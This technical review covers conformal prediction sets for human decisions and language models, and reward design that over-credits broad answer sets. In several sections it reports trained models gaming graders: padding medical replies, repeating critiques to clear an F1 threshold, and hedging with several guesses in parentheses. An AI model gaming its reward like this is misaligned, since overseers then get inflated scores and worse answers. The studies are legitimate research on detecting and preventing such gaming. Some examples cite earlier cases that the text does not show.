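*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial with 450 members of the public. Participants recognised objects in photographs shown for 0.22 seconds, named the emotion in online comments, or classified names in Wikipedia sentences. For each task, one group had no help, a second saw the model's three most probable answers, and a third saw a conformal set. The researchers matched the coverage rates of the two kinds of list, so the conformal sets differed from the three-answer lists only in length. Their length varied with the model's uncertainty and averaged between 1.7 and 2.5 answers.

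People were more accurate with conformal sets than with lists of three on all three tasks. On the comments task, for example, their accuracy was 59.1% with conformal sets and 55.4% with lists of three. Conformal sets had no consistent effect on speed.

Much of the benefit seems to come from sets with a single answer, where people were most accurate. The researchers repeated the comment task with a less efficient score, which raised the average set size from 2.49 answers to 2.77 at the same coverage target. People did about equally well on sets of the same length in both versions, but the less efficient score produced fewer one-answer sets. Overall accuracy fell by 2.2 points to 56.9%, a drop small enough to be chance, though it fits the other results.

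On two of the three tasks, however, the model's first choice alone was right more often than people who had the model's help. On the comments, it was right 67.2% of the time. Participants saw no probabilities and did not know which answer the model ranked first. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) identifies this as a general weakness, because even a perfectly rational user has no clear best way to use a set that doesn't show which answer is more likely. Showing the answers in order of probability might have helped more, but the trial did not test that.

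The effect of a list's length should also depend on the user's skill. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) describes two extremes. An expert who recognises the right answer whenever it is on the list has an accuracy equal to the coverage rate, however long the list is. If the right answer is on the list, someone who guesses at random from it is right half the time with two answers and a quarter of the time with four. Doctors and lawyers are presumably closer to the expert than the trial's participants were, so the trial may overstate how much they would gain from shorter lists.

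### Unequal benefits

*Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) reports a second trial, which tested whether the sets help equally with different groups of people. The 600 participants judged someone's occupation from a photograph or a short biography, or someone's emotion from a voice recording. The groups below are the people being judged, not the participants. Some participants saw sets from a single threshold, and others saw sets from a separate threshold for each group, which equalises the coverage rates. A value of 1.34 means that the odds of a right answer were 34% higher than without help.

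| Task | Group | Single threshold | Separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Younger people | 1.34 | 1.37 |
| Photographs | Older people | 1.08 | 0.91 |
| Biographies | Women | 1.46 | 1.91 |
| Biographies | Men | 1.63 | 1.44 |
| Voice recordings | Women | 1.34 | 1.43 |
| Voice recordings | Men | 1.36 | 1.12 |

Equalising the coverage rates made the benefits less equal in all three tasks, probably because of set size. When one group is harder for a model, the only way to raise that group's coverage rate is to list more answers, which makes the sets less helpful. In the photograph task, separate thresholds cut the largest difference in coverage rate between age groups from 11.4 percentage points to 2.6, but raised the largest difference in average set size from 0.75 answers to 3.16. The apparent harm for older people (0.91) could be due to chance, since several of the individual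 figures are uncertain. The evidence for the overall pattern is stronger because it appeared in all three tasks.

Liu and colleagues extended this work to five conformal methods and a fourth task, predicting income, with language models in place of human participants. On the three tasks with human data, separate thresholds also made the benefit less equal than a single threshold did when language models took part, but the size of the effect was often far from that measured with people. For the biographies, separate thresholds raised the measure of inequality from 12% to 33% with people, but only from 6.9% to 8.1% with the language model. Language models are therefore useful substitutes for people when ranking methods, but not when estimating how much harm a method would do.

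In all four tasks, methods with more equal set sizes tended to give more equal benefits, while methods with more equal coverage rates tended to give less equal benefits. Each trend is based on five methods, so it is only suggestive. Liu and colleagues recommend grouping the possible answers by difficulty, instead of grouping the people, and setting a threshold for each group of answers. This gave a good balance between accuracy and equal benefit. But it doesn't guarantee the same coverage rate for every group of people, so a hospital that adopted it would have to check separately how often the true disease is missing from the lists for its older patients.

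## Guarantees for free-text answers and training for smaller sets

Split conformal prediction needs a fixed list of options to score, but free-text questions have no such list. A program can only request answers from the model one at a time and decide which to keep and when to stop.

### Sampling until the set is good enough

Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Language Modeling*, turned these decisions into a procedure with a guarantee. The program rejects an answer if its quality score is too low or if it closely resembles one already in the set. It stops when the set's score is high enough or after a fixed number of attempts. The quality score is the model's probability for the text, adjusted for length, and the set's score can be the sum of its members' quality scores.

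Suppose the program requires a quality of at least 0.10 and stops once the total reaches 0.65. For the patient with fever and abdominal pain, it might proceed as follows.

| Answer sampled | Quality | Decision | Total for the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appendicitis | 0.40 | Add | 0.40 |
| Acute appendicitis | 0.35 | Reject (too similar) | 0.40 |
| Pulled muscle | 0.05 | Reject (low quality) | 0.40 |
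| Kidney stone | 0.30 | Add and stop | 0.70 |

The method sets its thresholds for similarity, quality and stopping using calibration questions with known answers. For each combination of thresholds, it counts the misses, which are questions whose finished set contains no acceptable answer. It then computes the probability of getting that many misses or fewer if the true error rate were as high as the permitted rate. Quach and colleagues accept a combination if this probability is at most 5%. With 100 questions and a permitted rate of 10%, the probability is 2.4% for four misses and 5.8% for five, so a combination passes with up to four misses.

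If the researchers tested many combinations, some might pass by luck. They therefore use some of the calibration questions to find promising combinations, then test those combinations in a fixed order on the remaining questions. The program then picks a passing combination that gives small sets and wastes few samples.

The chosen thresholds give sets with at least one acceptable answer for at least 90% of new questions, with a probability of at least 95% over the choice of calibration questions. This is stronger than the split conformal guarantee, which holds only on average over possible calibration sets. It requires stricter thresholds, since the sets can miss on only four of 100 calibration questions to guarantee a miss rate of at most 10% on new ones.

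Quach and colleagues tested the method on chest X-ray reports, news summaries and trivia questions, with at most 20 samples per question. The average miss rate never exceeded the permitted rate. On the trivia questions, stopping rules based on quality gave sets less than half as large as those from a rule that only counted samples. On the two tasks with longer texts, both kinds of rule gave sets of similar size.

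When a doctor receives several X-ray reports and at least one is acceptable, the doctor still has to work out which one. The method therefore includes a separate guarantee for individual sentences. The program keeps only sentences that score above another threshold, which is set so that, for a chosen share of patients, every sentence kept is correct. It might keep "the heart is moderately enlarged" and drop a doubtful sentence about fluid in the lungs.

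### When no sample is right

More samples help only if the model sometimes gives an acceptable answer. If every sample had an independent 30% chance of being acceptable, seven samples would bring the error rate below 10%, because 0.7⁷ is about 0.08. But the chance differs between questions, and for some it is close to zero. If no combination of thresholds passes the test, Quach and colleagues' procedure returns no answer set.

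Li and colleagues' cut-off rule also produced the lists of one, three and four statutes for the killing over the footpath. They calculate the limit in advance. This limit, the minimum achievable risk, is the error rate that remains when the set includes every sample. For example, a model could write 20 diagnoses for each of nine earlier patients, and a program could score each diagnosis for reliability.

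| Patient | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score of a correct diagnosis | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.22 | none | none |

The rule requires (misses + 1) / (n + 1) to be no higher than the permitted error rate. A rate of 40% allows three misses, so the cut-off can be 0.45, which misses the correct diagnosis for patient 7. A rate of 30% allows two misses and lowers the cut-off to 0.22. A rate of 20% allows only one miss, which is impossible at any cut-off because the samples for patients 8 and 9 contain no correct diagnosis.

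Li and colleagues estimate the minimum as misses / (n + 1), which is 20% here, although their own rule cannot go below 30%. The difference is 10 percentage points with nine patients, but only 0.05 points with the 2,000 calibration questions per dataset in their main experiments.

They tested five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on six sets of questions, including two from medical exams with the answer options removed. Coverage usually fell short of the target when the permitted error rate was below the estimated minimum, and matched or exceeded the target when the rate was above it. Taking more samples lowered the minimum, but each additional sample helped less. Merging near-identical answers made the answer sets smaller.

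An answer counted as acceptable if a language program rated its similarity to the reference answer at 0.7 or higher. A stricter requirement raised the minimum risk and made the sets larger. Two different diagnoses can have similar wording, so a set that meets the coverage target under this rule may still omit the correct disease.

### Estimating what the model has not said yet

In *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen*, Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues let an answer set include an entry called "Everything Else", which stands for every answer the model has not given. A set with this entry always counts as covering the right answer but gives the user little information, so their method is designed to use the entry as rarely as possible.

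Suppose ten sampled answers about a patient's diagnosis include appendicitis four times, a kidney stone and a urinary infection twice each, and a bowel infection and a hernia once each. The Good–Turing estimator estimates the chance that the next sample is a new answer by dividing the number of answers seen exactly once by the number of samples, which here gives 2/10, or 20%. Noorani and colleagues derive a similar formula for how much one more sample would reduce this chance. It divides twice the number of answers seen exactly twice by the square of the number of samples, which here gives 4/100, or 4 percentage points. The program keeps sampling until this estimated reduction falls below a threshold. It adds "Everything Else" only to sets that already include every sampled answer.

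These formulas describe what the model is likely to output next, which may not be true. If a model gives the same wrong answer ten times, the estimated chance of a new answer is zero. When this happens often, calibration still maintains the coverage rate by adding "Everything Else" to more sets.

The table shows how often sets needed the extra entry. Noorani and colleagues added that entry to Quach and colleagues' method and to SCOPE-Gen, a later variant. They gave their own method the same average number of samples.

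| Task and coverage target | Quach and colleagues | SCOPE-Gen | Noorani and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying shapes, 60% | 40% | 38% | 7% |
| School mathematics, 95% | 70% | 61% | 16% |
| Working out dates, 70% | 32% | 51% | 25% |

On the mathematics problems, 79% of the new method's sets contained the right answer without the extra entry, compared with 23% for Quach and colleagues' method. These figures are rough because each task had at most 300 questions, half of which were used for calibration. The 16% varied by about 14 points between random splits.

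### Models that search before they answer

Some models look up documents several times before they answer, so a program must also decide when the model has searched enough. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) propose a method for this, called MiCP, in *Adaptive Stopping for Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning*. At each turn, the model writes 15 answers and a program groups those with the same meaning. If the answers agree closely enough, the search stops. Each turn has its own threshold and its own share of the permitted errors, so the search can stop early on easy questions and continue on harder ones. The final set contains the groups from all turns so far that pass a calibrated cut-off. If the search runs to the last turn, the set also includes "Can't Answer".

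The researchers used 300 questions per dataset to divide up the permitted errors, another 300 for calibration and 300 for testing. Coverage met the target in nearly every test. The table gives results for two of the three models, averaged over coverage targets from 75% to 95%. Without early stopping, every search takes three turns.

| Dataset | Qwen3.5-9B: turns | Answers per set | Without early stopping | GPT-4o-mini: turns | Answers per set | Without early stopping |
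|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 2.5 | 5.6 | 5.8 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 1.8 | 7.3 | 8.6 | 2.3 | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| HotpotQA | 2.6 | 10.8 | 11.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 2.7 |
| Natural Questions | 2.6 | 19.6 | 21.2 | 3.0 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| MuSiQue | 2.7 | 43.3 | 42.0 | 2.9 | 19.6 | 25.1 |

MiCP usually saves some searching, but its effect on set size is mixed. Across all three models, early stopping gave smaller sets in 12 of 18 comparisons and larger sets in 5. A set of 43 answers to a MuSiQue question, which has one accepted answer, is also too large for most purposes.

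The coverage rate means less here than in a multiple-choice exam, because a set with "Can't Answer" counts as a success when none of the samples is right. Suppose the samples contain the right answer for 60% of questions and the program keeps it in 90% of those cases. The user then sees the right answer for only 54% of questions, even though the reported coverage rate can be above 90%.

### Training a model to need shorter sets

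A better model gives smaller sets at the same coverage rate, so a trainer can adjust the model with the aim of shrinking its sets. This approach, conformal training, began with image classifiers. In *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Training with Provably Controllable Learning Bounds*, Jia, Shi and colleagues (2025) give more weight to images whose true label the classifier ranks low, and report that this reduces set size by 21% on average. Most of the gain comes from one collection of object photographs, where the reduction averages 52%. On the other two image datasets it averages 6%, and in one comparison the sets grew.

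*CoFineLLM* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros, 2025) applies the idea to a language model that plans a robot's actions. At each step, the model chooses among six actions, such as turning left or picking up an object. The robot carries out the action if the conformal set contains only one and asks a person for help if it contains several, so smaller sets mean fewer interruptions.

The training loss has two parts. The first is the usual penalty for giving the correct action a low probability. The second applies when the set contains both the correct action and a wrong one, and it equals the amount by which the probability of the most probable wrong action exceeds the cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.20, a correct action at 0.60 and a wrong one at 0.30, this second penalty is 0.10. If the wrong action falls to 0.15, the penalty is zero. The actual formula replaces the sharp condition on the correct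 action with a smooth curve so that gradient-based training works. The trainer periodically recomputes the cut-off on 400 calibration missions because the model's probabilities change during training.

The researchers trained Gemma3-1B, a small open model, on 4,000 missions in a simulated grid world and tested it on 400 others. They trained it for a coverage target of 95% and also tested the same model at other targets.

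| Coverage target | Steps needing help: ordinary training | CoFineLLM | Missions with no help: ordinary training | CoFineLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 3.7% | 1.0% | 76.3% | 92.2% |
| 90% | 7.2% | 4.4% | 60.0% | 70.3% |
| 95% | 12.7% | 9.7% | 41.2% | 49.8% |
| 96% | 14.4% | 13.3% | 37.8% | 38.3% |

At the 95% target, the average set shrank only from 1.138 actions to 1.109, but this let the robot complete noticeably more missions alone. Measured coverage was 98.7% with both kinds of training. Wang and colleagues also tried an older loss designed for image classifiers, but the model learned nothing from it. They attribute this to the untrained model being confident and wrong, which left the older loss almost flat. The ordinary penalty in CoFineLLM avoids this problem.

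### Training a program to choose between two models

Learning can also happen outside the language model. In *Conformal Constrained Policy Optimization for Cost-Effective LLM Agents* (2025), Si, Jang and colleagues train a small network to combine the answers of a cheap model and GPT-4o. In each round, the cheap model reasons and answers, then GPT-4o checks that answer and gives its own short answer. The network can accept either answer or start another round, up to a limit of four. It assigns each action a probability, and the program follows every action whose probability is above a threshold, so one question can produce several answers.

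Training is meant to lower the cost of using GPT-4o while keeping coverage at the target. The threshold should fall after a miss, so that more actions qualify, and rise slightly after a success. The published formula does the opposite, presumably because of a sign error. After training, Si and colleagues set the final threshold on 200 held-out questions and test on 200 others. The table compares this method with a network trained without the threshold and calibrated only afterwards. The coverage target is 90%, the cheap model is LLaMA-2-7B, and the costs are for the whole test.

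| Questions | Method | Cost in cents | Coverage | Answers per set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Calibrated only afterwards | 7.84 | 90.5% | 2.19 |
| HotpotQA | Threshold in training | 6.55 | 90.2% | 2.35 |
| HotpotQA | Threshold and size penalty | 7.03 | 90.3% | 2.22 |
| MMLU | Calibrated only afterwards | 22.25 | 90.2% | 4.20 |
| MMLU | Threshold in training | 7.95 | 92.0% | 2.14 |
| MMLU | Threshold and size penalty | 8.07 | 90.7% | 1.48 |

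Including the threshold in training cut costs on both sets of questions, but it shortened the answer sets only on MMLU. Even that result depends on the cheap model, since with LLaMA-3.2-3B the average MMLU set grew from 2.36 answers to 2.66. MMLU questions have four options, so the average of 4.20 probably includes repeated answers. As with MiCP, a question counts as covered if no sequence of actions could have produced the right answer.

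None of these experiments used a medical or legal question set. CoFineLLM controls a robot in a grid world, HotpotQA is trivia, and MMLU covers a broad range of school and professional subjects.

### Why a trained model needs a new threshold

A cut-off is valid only for the model that produced the calibration scores. In the earlier example with nine patients, a permitted error rate of 20% gave a cut-off of 0.28. Suppose reinforcement learning then makes the model more confident, and it gives the true diseases of nine fresh patients these probabilities:

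0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.95, 0.90, 0.82, 0.20, 0.10, 0.02

The old cut-off would include the true disease for only six of these patients. Recalibrating on them gives a cut-off of 0.10, which includes the true disease for eight and restores the 80% guarantee for later patients.

The patients must be new to the model. If it had trained on these nine, it might have memorised them and given every true disease a probability above 0.95. The cut-off would then also be above 0.95, and the model would leave out the true disease of many later patients. The guarantee would no longer apply, because patients the model has trained on are not exchangeable with later ones.

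The same problem arises when a trainer uses conformal sets to compute a reward. The reward changes the model, which changes the scores, so the coverage rate at the start of training may not hold at the end. Recomputing the cut-off during training keeps the reward up to date, but it also lets the calibration questions influence the model. This influence is probably small in CoFineLLM, because it passes only through the cut-off. But the paper's main text doesn't describe a fresh calibration set for the finished model, so the 98.7% coverage on separate test missions is better evidence than the formal guarantee. Si and colleagues' final step is a clearer example of recalibration.

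Rewarding small sets alone causes a different failure. If the reward were minus the number of answers, an empty list would score highest, at 0, so the model would learn to list nothing and coverage would fall to zero. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan describe the same problem in *Adaptive Coverage Policies in Conformal Prediction* (2026) for a network that picks a permitted error rate for each question. They prevent it by adding a penalty that rises with that rate. In reinforcement learning, a reward for each hit also prevents this failure. Recomputing the cut-off helps too, because the cut-off falls when the model lowers all its probabilities.

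A user can also break the guarantee after training by choosing the error rate after seeing the data. In an example from Gauthier and colleagues, a doctor sees seven diagnoses at 99% coverage and finds that 98% would give only three. Switching to the shorter list is sensible, but the ordinary guarantee then no longer holds. Gauthier and colleagues use a different statistical test that permits the switch and keeps the average ratio of the actual error rate to the chosen one at or below 1. The resulting sets are usually longer than ordinary conformal sets. In one comparison on photographs with ten classes, they averaged 1.33 answers, against 0.98 for ordinary sets at the same fixed error rate. Letting the network adjust the error rate for each photograph reduced the average to 1.23.

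### Learned sets and calibrated sets

Training with a set-valued reward and conformal calibration both produce lists, but for different purposes.

| | Learned set | Calibrated set |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The highest average reward, such as F1 or the number of hits | A chosen coverage rate, with short lists if possible |
| Promise for new questions | None | The chosen rate, on average, for questions like the calibration ones |
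| Effect of a weak model | Lists that leave out right answers | Long lists, or no valid cut-off |
| Effect on the model | Changes what it can produce | None |

Training with a set-valued reward can be combined with a coverage guarantee. A trainer could first train a model with the reward and then freeze it. The frozen model would answer a few hundred new questions exactly as it will in later use, and give each answer a score. The trainer would then choose a coverage target and set the score cut-off to meet it. Si and colleagues' method and CoFineLLM come close to this, but neither trains a language model to write a list of answers.

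A cut-off can only remove answers, so the minimum achievable risk still applies. In Multi-Answer RL, Puri and colleagues' lists of three answers contained the right answer to only 27% of their HotPotQA questions, so calibrating a single list per question could not bring the error rate below about 73%. The program would have to combine several lists, and the scores would have to separate right answers from wrong ones better than the model's stated confidences did.

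Set-valued training could lower that minimum, since Puri and colleagues' list model produced more correct diagnoses, and more varied ones, than the model trained on single answers. A direct test would be to calibrate both models to the same coverage rate on the same new patients and compare the average length of their lists. If the list model reached 90% coverage with fewer diagnoses, set-valued training would have made the guarantee more useful.

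## When the grader gives too much credit to broad answers

Over-crediting means giving a broad answer set more reward than its usefulness or correctness warrants. For example, a long list can meet a coverage target and earn a high reward without helping anyone.

### Four ways to over-credit a list

The last column of the table gives set F1 when the grader merges synonyms and lets each answer match only one reference.

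| Fault in the grading | Reference set | Reply | Reward | Set F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall alone | Sections 302 and 147 | All seven sections in PROSLEX | 1 | 0.44 |
| Any right answer passes | Appendicitis | Appendicitis, kidney stone, urinary infection, bowel infection | 1 | 0.40 |
| Synonyms count twice | Heart attack | Heart attack, myocardial infarction, pulmonary embolism | 0.80 | 0.67 |
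| One vague answer matches several references | Pneumonia, tuberculosis, bronchitis | Chest infection | 1 | 0.50 |

The first two faults both let a model earn full marks by listing every candidate, such as all seven sections of the penal code that PROSLEX covers.

"Heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" name the same condition, but a grader that checks entries one at a time approves both, which raises precision from 1/2 to 2/3. "Chest infection" fits all three diseases in the last row, and if the grader lets it match all three, the reply has perfect precision and recall.

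Adding precision to the reward helps when the grader measures only recall or passes any list that contains a right answer. It does not help when the matching rule gives credit for synonyms or vague answers, because they inflate precision too, and therefore set F1.

### What a coverage reward did to medical answers

The most detailed evidence comes from free-text answers. In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained models with rubrics, which are lists of things a good reply should contain. The usual reward is the weighted share of rubric items that the reply satisfies, which is a form of recall. In RubricHub, the dataset they used, about 90% of the items require something to be present and only 8.6% require something to be absent.

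When Qwen2.5-7B was trained on 12,519 medical questions, recall soon levelled off, but precision kept falling and the replies kept getting longer. In one reply to a question about whether allergies cause coughing, the model answered, signed off with "Stay well!", then answered the same question again under a new heading, and again after that.

Ryu and colleagues' alternative, FORK, adds a measure of precision in four steps:

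1. A language model splits the reply into units of about one sentence and drops greetings and headings.
2. It matches each satisfied rubric item to every sentence that contributes to it. Each item has one credit, which these sentences share equally.
3. It sets a threshold for the reply, and sentences with at least that much credit count as necessary.
4. It judges separately whether each sentence is factually correct.

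Precision is the share of sentences that are both necessary and correct. The reward is the F-beta score of precision and rubric recall.

Suppose the rubric for the cough question has three equally weighted items: whether allergies cause coughs, which medicine helps, and when to see a doctor. A reply with five true sentences might get these credits.

| Sentence | Rubric item | Credit |
|---|---|---|
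| Allergies can cause coughing. | Cause | 1 |
| Cetirizine, an antihistamine, can help. | Medicine | 1/2 |
| Loratadine, another antihistamine, can also help. | Medicine | 1/2 |
| See a doctor if the cough lasts over eight weeks. | Doctor | 1 |
| Many people have coughs in winter. | None | 0 |

With a threshold of 0.6, only two sentences count as necessary, so precision is 2/5 and F1 is 0.57. With a threshold of 0.4, four count, and F1 is 0.89. Because credit is shared equally, the two sentences about medicine pass or fail together, although one would be enough. The incentive is still sound, because if the model drops loratadine and the remark about winter, every remaining sentence gets full credit and F1 is 1.

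In a check on 40 replies, the researchers deleted sentences one by one, starting with those the method marked as unnecessary. Recall barely fell until 40% of the sentences were gone. When they instead asked the language model which sentences were necessary, recall fell gradually from early on.

### Win rates with and without precision

GPT-5.4 compared each trained model's replies with those of the untrained model, without seeing the rubrics. The last column is for HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, and the other figures are for RubricHub's medical test questions.

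| Training reward | Recall | Precision | Length | Win rate | Win rate, HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.6% | 46.6% | 2,432 | – | – |
| Coverage | 35.7% | 25.5% | 9,195 | 3.1% | 7.1% |
| Coverage, with new items added during training | 38.7% | 26.8% | 8,736 | 10.6% | 22.1% |
| Coverage, with items for necessity and correctness | 37.6% | 27.6% | 8,457 | 4.3% | 18.5% |
| Overall preference | 27.5% | 47.5% | 3,584 | 65.4% | 71.6% |
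| FORK (β = 1) | 32.5% | 53.2% | 3,533 | 68.0% | 74.1% |

The paper's summary compares FORK's 68.0% and 74.1% with 10.6% and 22.1% for the original coverage reward. In the results table, however, those lower figures belong to OnlineRubrics, the version that adds new items during training. The plain coverage reward did worse, at 3.1% and 7.1%.

The lengths are probably in characters. If so, the coverage model wrote close to its 2,000-token limit on average, and might have written more without it.

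Adding a rubric item against padding hardly helped, probably because a long reply loses credit on that item but gains it on several others. FORK avoids this problem by using the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays low when precision is low. When Ryu and colleagues used a simple average instead, recall fell from 32.5% to 26.2%, while precision rose only from 53.2% to 55.3%.

FORK lowered recall somewhat. Setting β to 1.25 restored it on the medical test questions (35.8%), with replies less than half as long as the coverage model's. On ResearchQA, a science benchmark, recall was 58.9% with FORK and 64.4% with the coverage reward, but FORK's win rate was far higher (67.1% against 16.1%).

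The "overall preference" row is the strongest baseline for FORK. Its reward comes from a language model that judges whether the new reply is better than the untrained model's reply, and its win rates are within three points of FORK's. With a different judging prompt, its win rate on HealthBench was slightly higher than FORK's (89.4% against 88.6%). FORK has a clearer advantage in recall.

GPT-5.4 also scored the replies from 1 to 7 on several qualities. The coverage model fell from 5.58 to 1.14 for conciseness and from 4.90 to 3.77 for factual correctness, so length alone does not explain its poor win rate. FORK scored about the same as the untrained model for correctness (4.81) and lower for conciseness (4.49). It beat the untrained model mainly on completeness and safety.

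### How far rubrics resemble reference sets

When free text is graded against a rubric, each rubric item is like an entry in a reference set, and each sentence is like an answer. In an answer set, each hit counts once towards precision and once towards recall. But in free text, one sentence can satisfy three rubric items, or three sentences can together satisfy one, so precision counts sentences while recall counts rubric items.

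A more important difference is that the sentences in a reply are all meant to be true together, whereas the diagnoses in a list can be rival possibilities. Listing a kidney stone as a possibility is not a factual error if the patient turns out to have appendicitis. The FORK results are therefore good evidence about padding, but they provide little evidence about how many alternatives a model should offer when it is unsure.

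FORK counts a sentence as necessary only if the rubric covers it, so a true and useful sentence outside the rubric lowers precision. Set-valued rewards share this weakness, because a correct answer missing from the reference set also lowers precision.

### Repeated critiques and answers in parentheses

In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to compare two replies, criticise them and pick the better one. Part of its reward depended on how well its criticisms matched those of a human reviewer. When this match was measured by recall, the model produced more and more criticisms. Its reward rose, but it did worse on benchmarks.

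The researchers switched to a reward based on F1. Late in a long training run, the model began repeating identical criticisms, its replies became far too long, and it picked the better reply less often. The model earned the extra reward only when its F1 was above 0.5, which may help explain the repetition. Suppose the reviewer made two points, and the model makes one of them plus two wrong ones. Its precision is 1/3, its recall is 1/2 and its F1 is 0.40, so it earns nothing extra. If it writes the correct point three times and the grader counts every copy, precision rises to 3/5 and F1 to 0.55, so it earns the extra reward.

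Wang and colleagues changed the grader's instructions so that it checks for repeated arguments first. They give no figures for how common the repetition was. The run also used a second, learned model to predict the reward, and that model may also have contributed to the problem.

Before training, they had compared several scoring methods on 49 criticisms that they had labelled by hand. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the grader, recall agreed with their labels on 46 of the 49 and F1 on 42. Recall was the most accurate method, but the model later learned to exploit it. Accuracy on ordinary replies is a poor guide to how reliable a grader will be in training. A better check would be to pad some of the test replies with wrong, repeated and vague entries and see whether their scores rise.

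In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) trained a small model to predict what a person would say next in a conversation. Another small model scored how similar the prediction was in meaning to the person's real words and how much of their information it included. The trained model sometimes put several possible lines in parentheses, so that one of them might match. It also wrote very long replies and repeated earlier parts of the conversation.

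The judge's score rose to about 1.8 out of 2 when the model could reason before answering. But when people compared its lines with the real ones in a blind test, it won none of the comparisons, while the untrained model had won 36.5%. Gandhi and colleagues don't report how often the model offered several options, so it is unclear how much that habit contributed to the failure.

They blocked some of the simpler tricks with filters and added a reward based on length, but the model found others. The tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger judge that was too expensive to use in training.

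### Limits, duplicates and separate grading

The simplest remedy is to cap the number of answers. The scoring program should enforce the cap, for example by ignoring everything after the third answer, because a model may not follow an instruction to keep its list short. A cap of three may suit a diagnosis, but it would be useless for a protein with 27 correct terms. A cap also lets the model pad every list up to the limit.

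*RecaLLM* (Whitecross and Rahimi, 2026) uses a softer limit for a model that copies evidence from long documents. The reward stops rising once the copied text overlaps enough with the right passage. The model can copy a certain number of excerpts without penalty, but the reward shrinks if it copies more. A similar rule for answer sets could allow a few answers without penalty and then reduce the reward for each additional one.

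Removing duplicates before scoring is also easy if the copies are identical. Synonyms are harder, because the program has to detect when different words mean the same thing. If it merges viral and bacterial meningitis, for example, it deletes a valid alternative that needs different treatment.

Grading each answer separately, and letting it match only one reference, deals with both duplicates and vague answers. The grader should also require the answer to be as specific as the reference, or "chest infection" would still count as one hit. The main drawback is computing time. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, comparing criticisms took 113 seconds per training step, while checking only which reply the model preferred took 2 seconds. Most of the comparison could run while the model was writing its next replies.

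Separate grading has worked in medicine. In *Optimizing Long-Form Clinical Text Generation with Claim-Based Rewards*, Jhaveri, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B to write a clinical note from a doctor-patient conversation. GPT-4o split each note into separate claims. Precision was the share of claims that the conversation supported, and recall was the share of facts from the conversation that the note included. With F1 as the reward, precision rose from 0.84 to 0.90 and recall from 0.65 to 0.69.

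Training and testing used the same scoring method, but GPT-5 also flagged fewer omissions and unsupported statements in the new notes. Jhaveri and colleagues did not train a model on recall alone, so the experiment doesn't show how much padding the precision term prevented.

### Does F1 penalise extra answers?

In *EAGER*, Adjali, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to extract events from text. For "Rebels attacked the airport", it should output an attack, with the rebels as attacker and the airport as target. They added a reward for avoiding extra entries, arguing that F1 does not explicitly penalise wrong predictions beyond those in the reference set.

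Taken literally, this is wrong, since a wrong entry lowers precision and therefore F1. EAGER's own term equals 1 minus the number of surplus entries divided by the size of the reference set, with a minimum of 0. It counts only entries beyond the reference set's size and doesn't check whether they are right. The table applies both scores to the question about Messi's three clubs. (The last column is for a formula from a customer-support study, described below.)

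| Reply | Set F1 | EAGER's term | Precision multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three right | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two right | 0.80 | 1 | 0.77 |
| Three right, one wrong | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Three right, three wrong | 0.67 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Three right, seven wrong | 0.46 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Three wrong | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Nothing | 0 | 1 | 0 |

On its own, EAGER's term would give full marks to three wrong clubs or to an empty list, so it works only alongside a score for correctness. It penalizes the first few surplus entries more than F1 does. The first wrong club lowers the score by 0.33, compared with 0.14 under F1, and each additional one lowers it by another 0.33 until the list is twice as long as the reference set. Further entries have no effect on EAGER's term, while F1 keeps falling.

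Adjali and colleagues were right that F1 had not prevented the problem, since extra entries were the most common kind of error in the model they trained on F1 and correct formatting alone. This is probably because a doubtful entry can still raise expected F1. As a rough guide, Lipton and colleagues' cut-off for pooled F1 is half the best achievable score. That model's average F1 was 27%, which would make an entry worth including if it had at least a 14% chance of being right.

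Adding the over-generation term raised the average F1 from 27.36% to 28.78% over seven datasets. Nearly all the gain came from M2E2, a news dataset, where F1 rose by nine points. The average gain across the other six was less than 0.2 points, and F1 fell on three of them.

### Multiplying by precision

Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026) compared several rewards for a customer-support model in *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*. They split past replies by human operators into claims and kept those the model could verify from its own records. Coverage was the share of these claims that the model's answer included. Precision was the share of the model's claims supported by the evidence it had looked up.

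The table gives results on 500 customer conversations. GPT-5.5 flagged answers that made unsupported claims, distorted the evidence or broke a company rule.

| Reward | Answers flagged | Addressed the customer's need | Gave an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision alone | 24.8% | 61.8% | 77.6% |
| Coverage alone | 76.7% | 86.8% | 81.2% |
| F1 | 32.5% | 68.3% | 81.2% |

Rewarding coverage alone had the same effect as in the medical experiment, since the model could add unsupported claims without penalty. When only precision was rewarded, the model became cautious, giving fewer answers and more often failing to address what the customer wanted.

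The researchers eventually replaced F1 with a precision multiplier:

precision × (0.3 + 0.7 × coverage)

This reward is never higher than precision. A reply with full coverage and a precision of 1/2 earns 0.50, compared with 0.67 under F1. Because of the multiplier, a fully supported answer that contains none of the operator's claims still earns 0.3, compared with 0 under F1.

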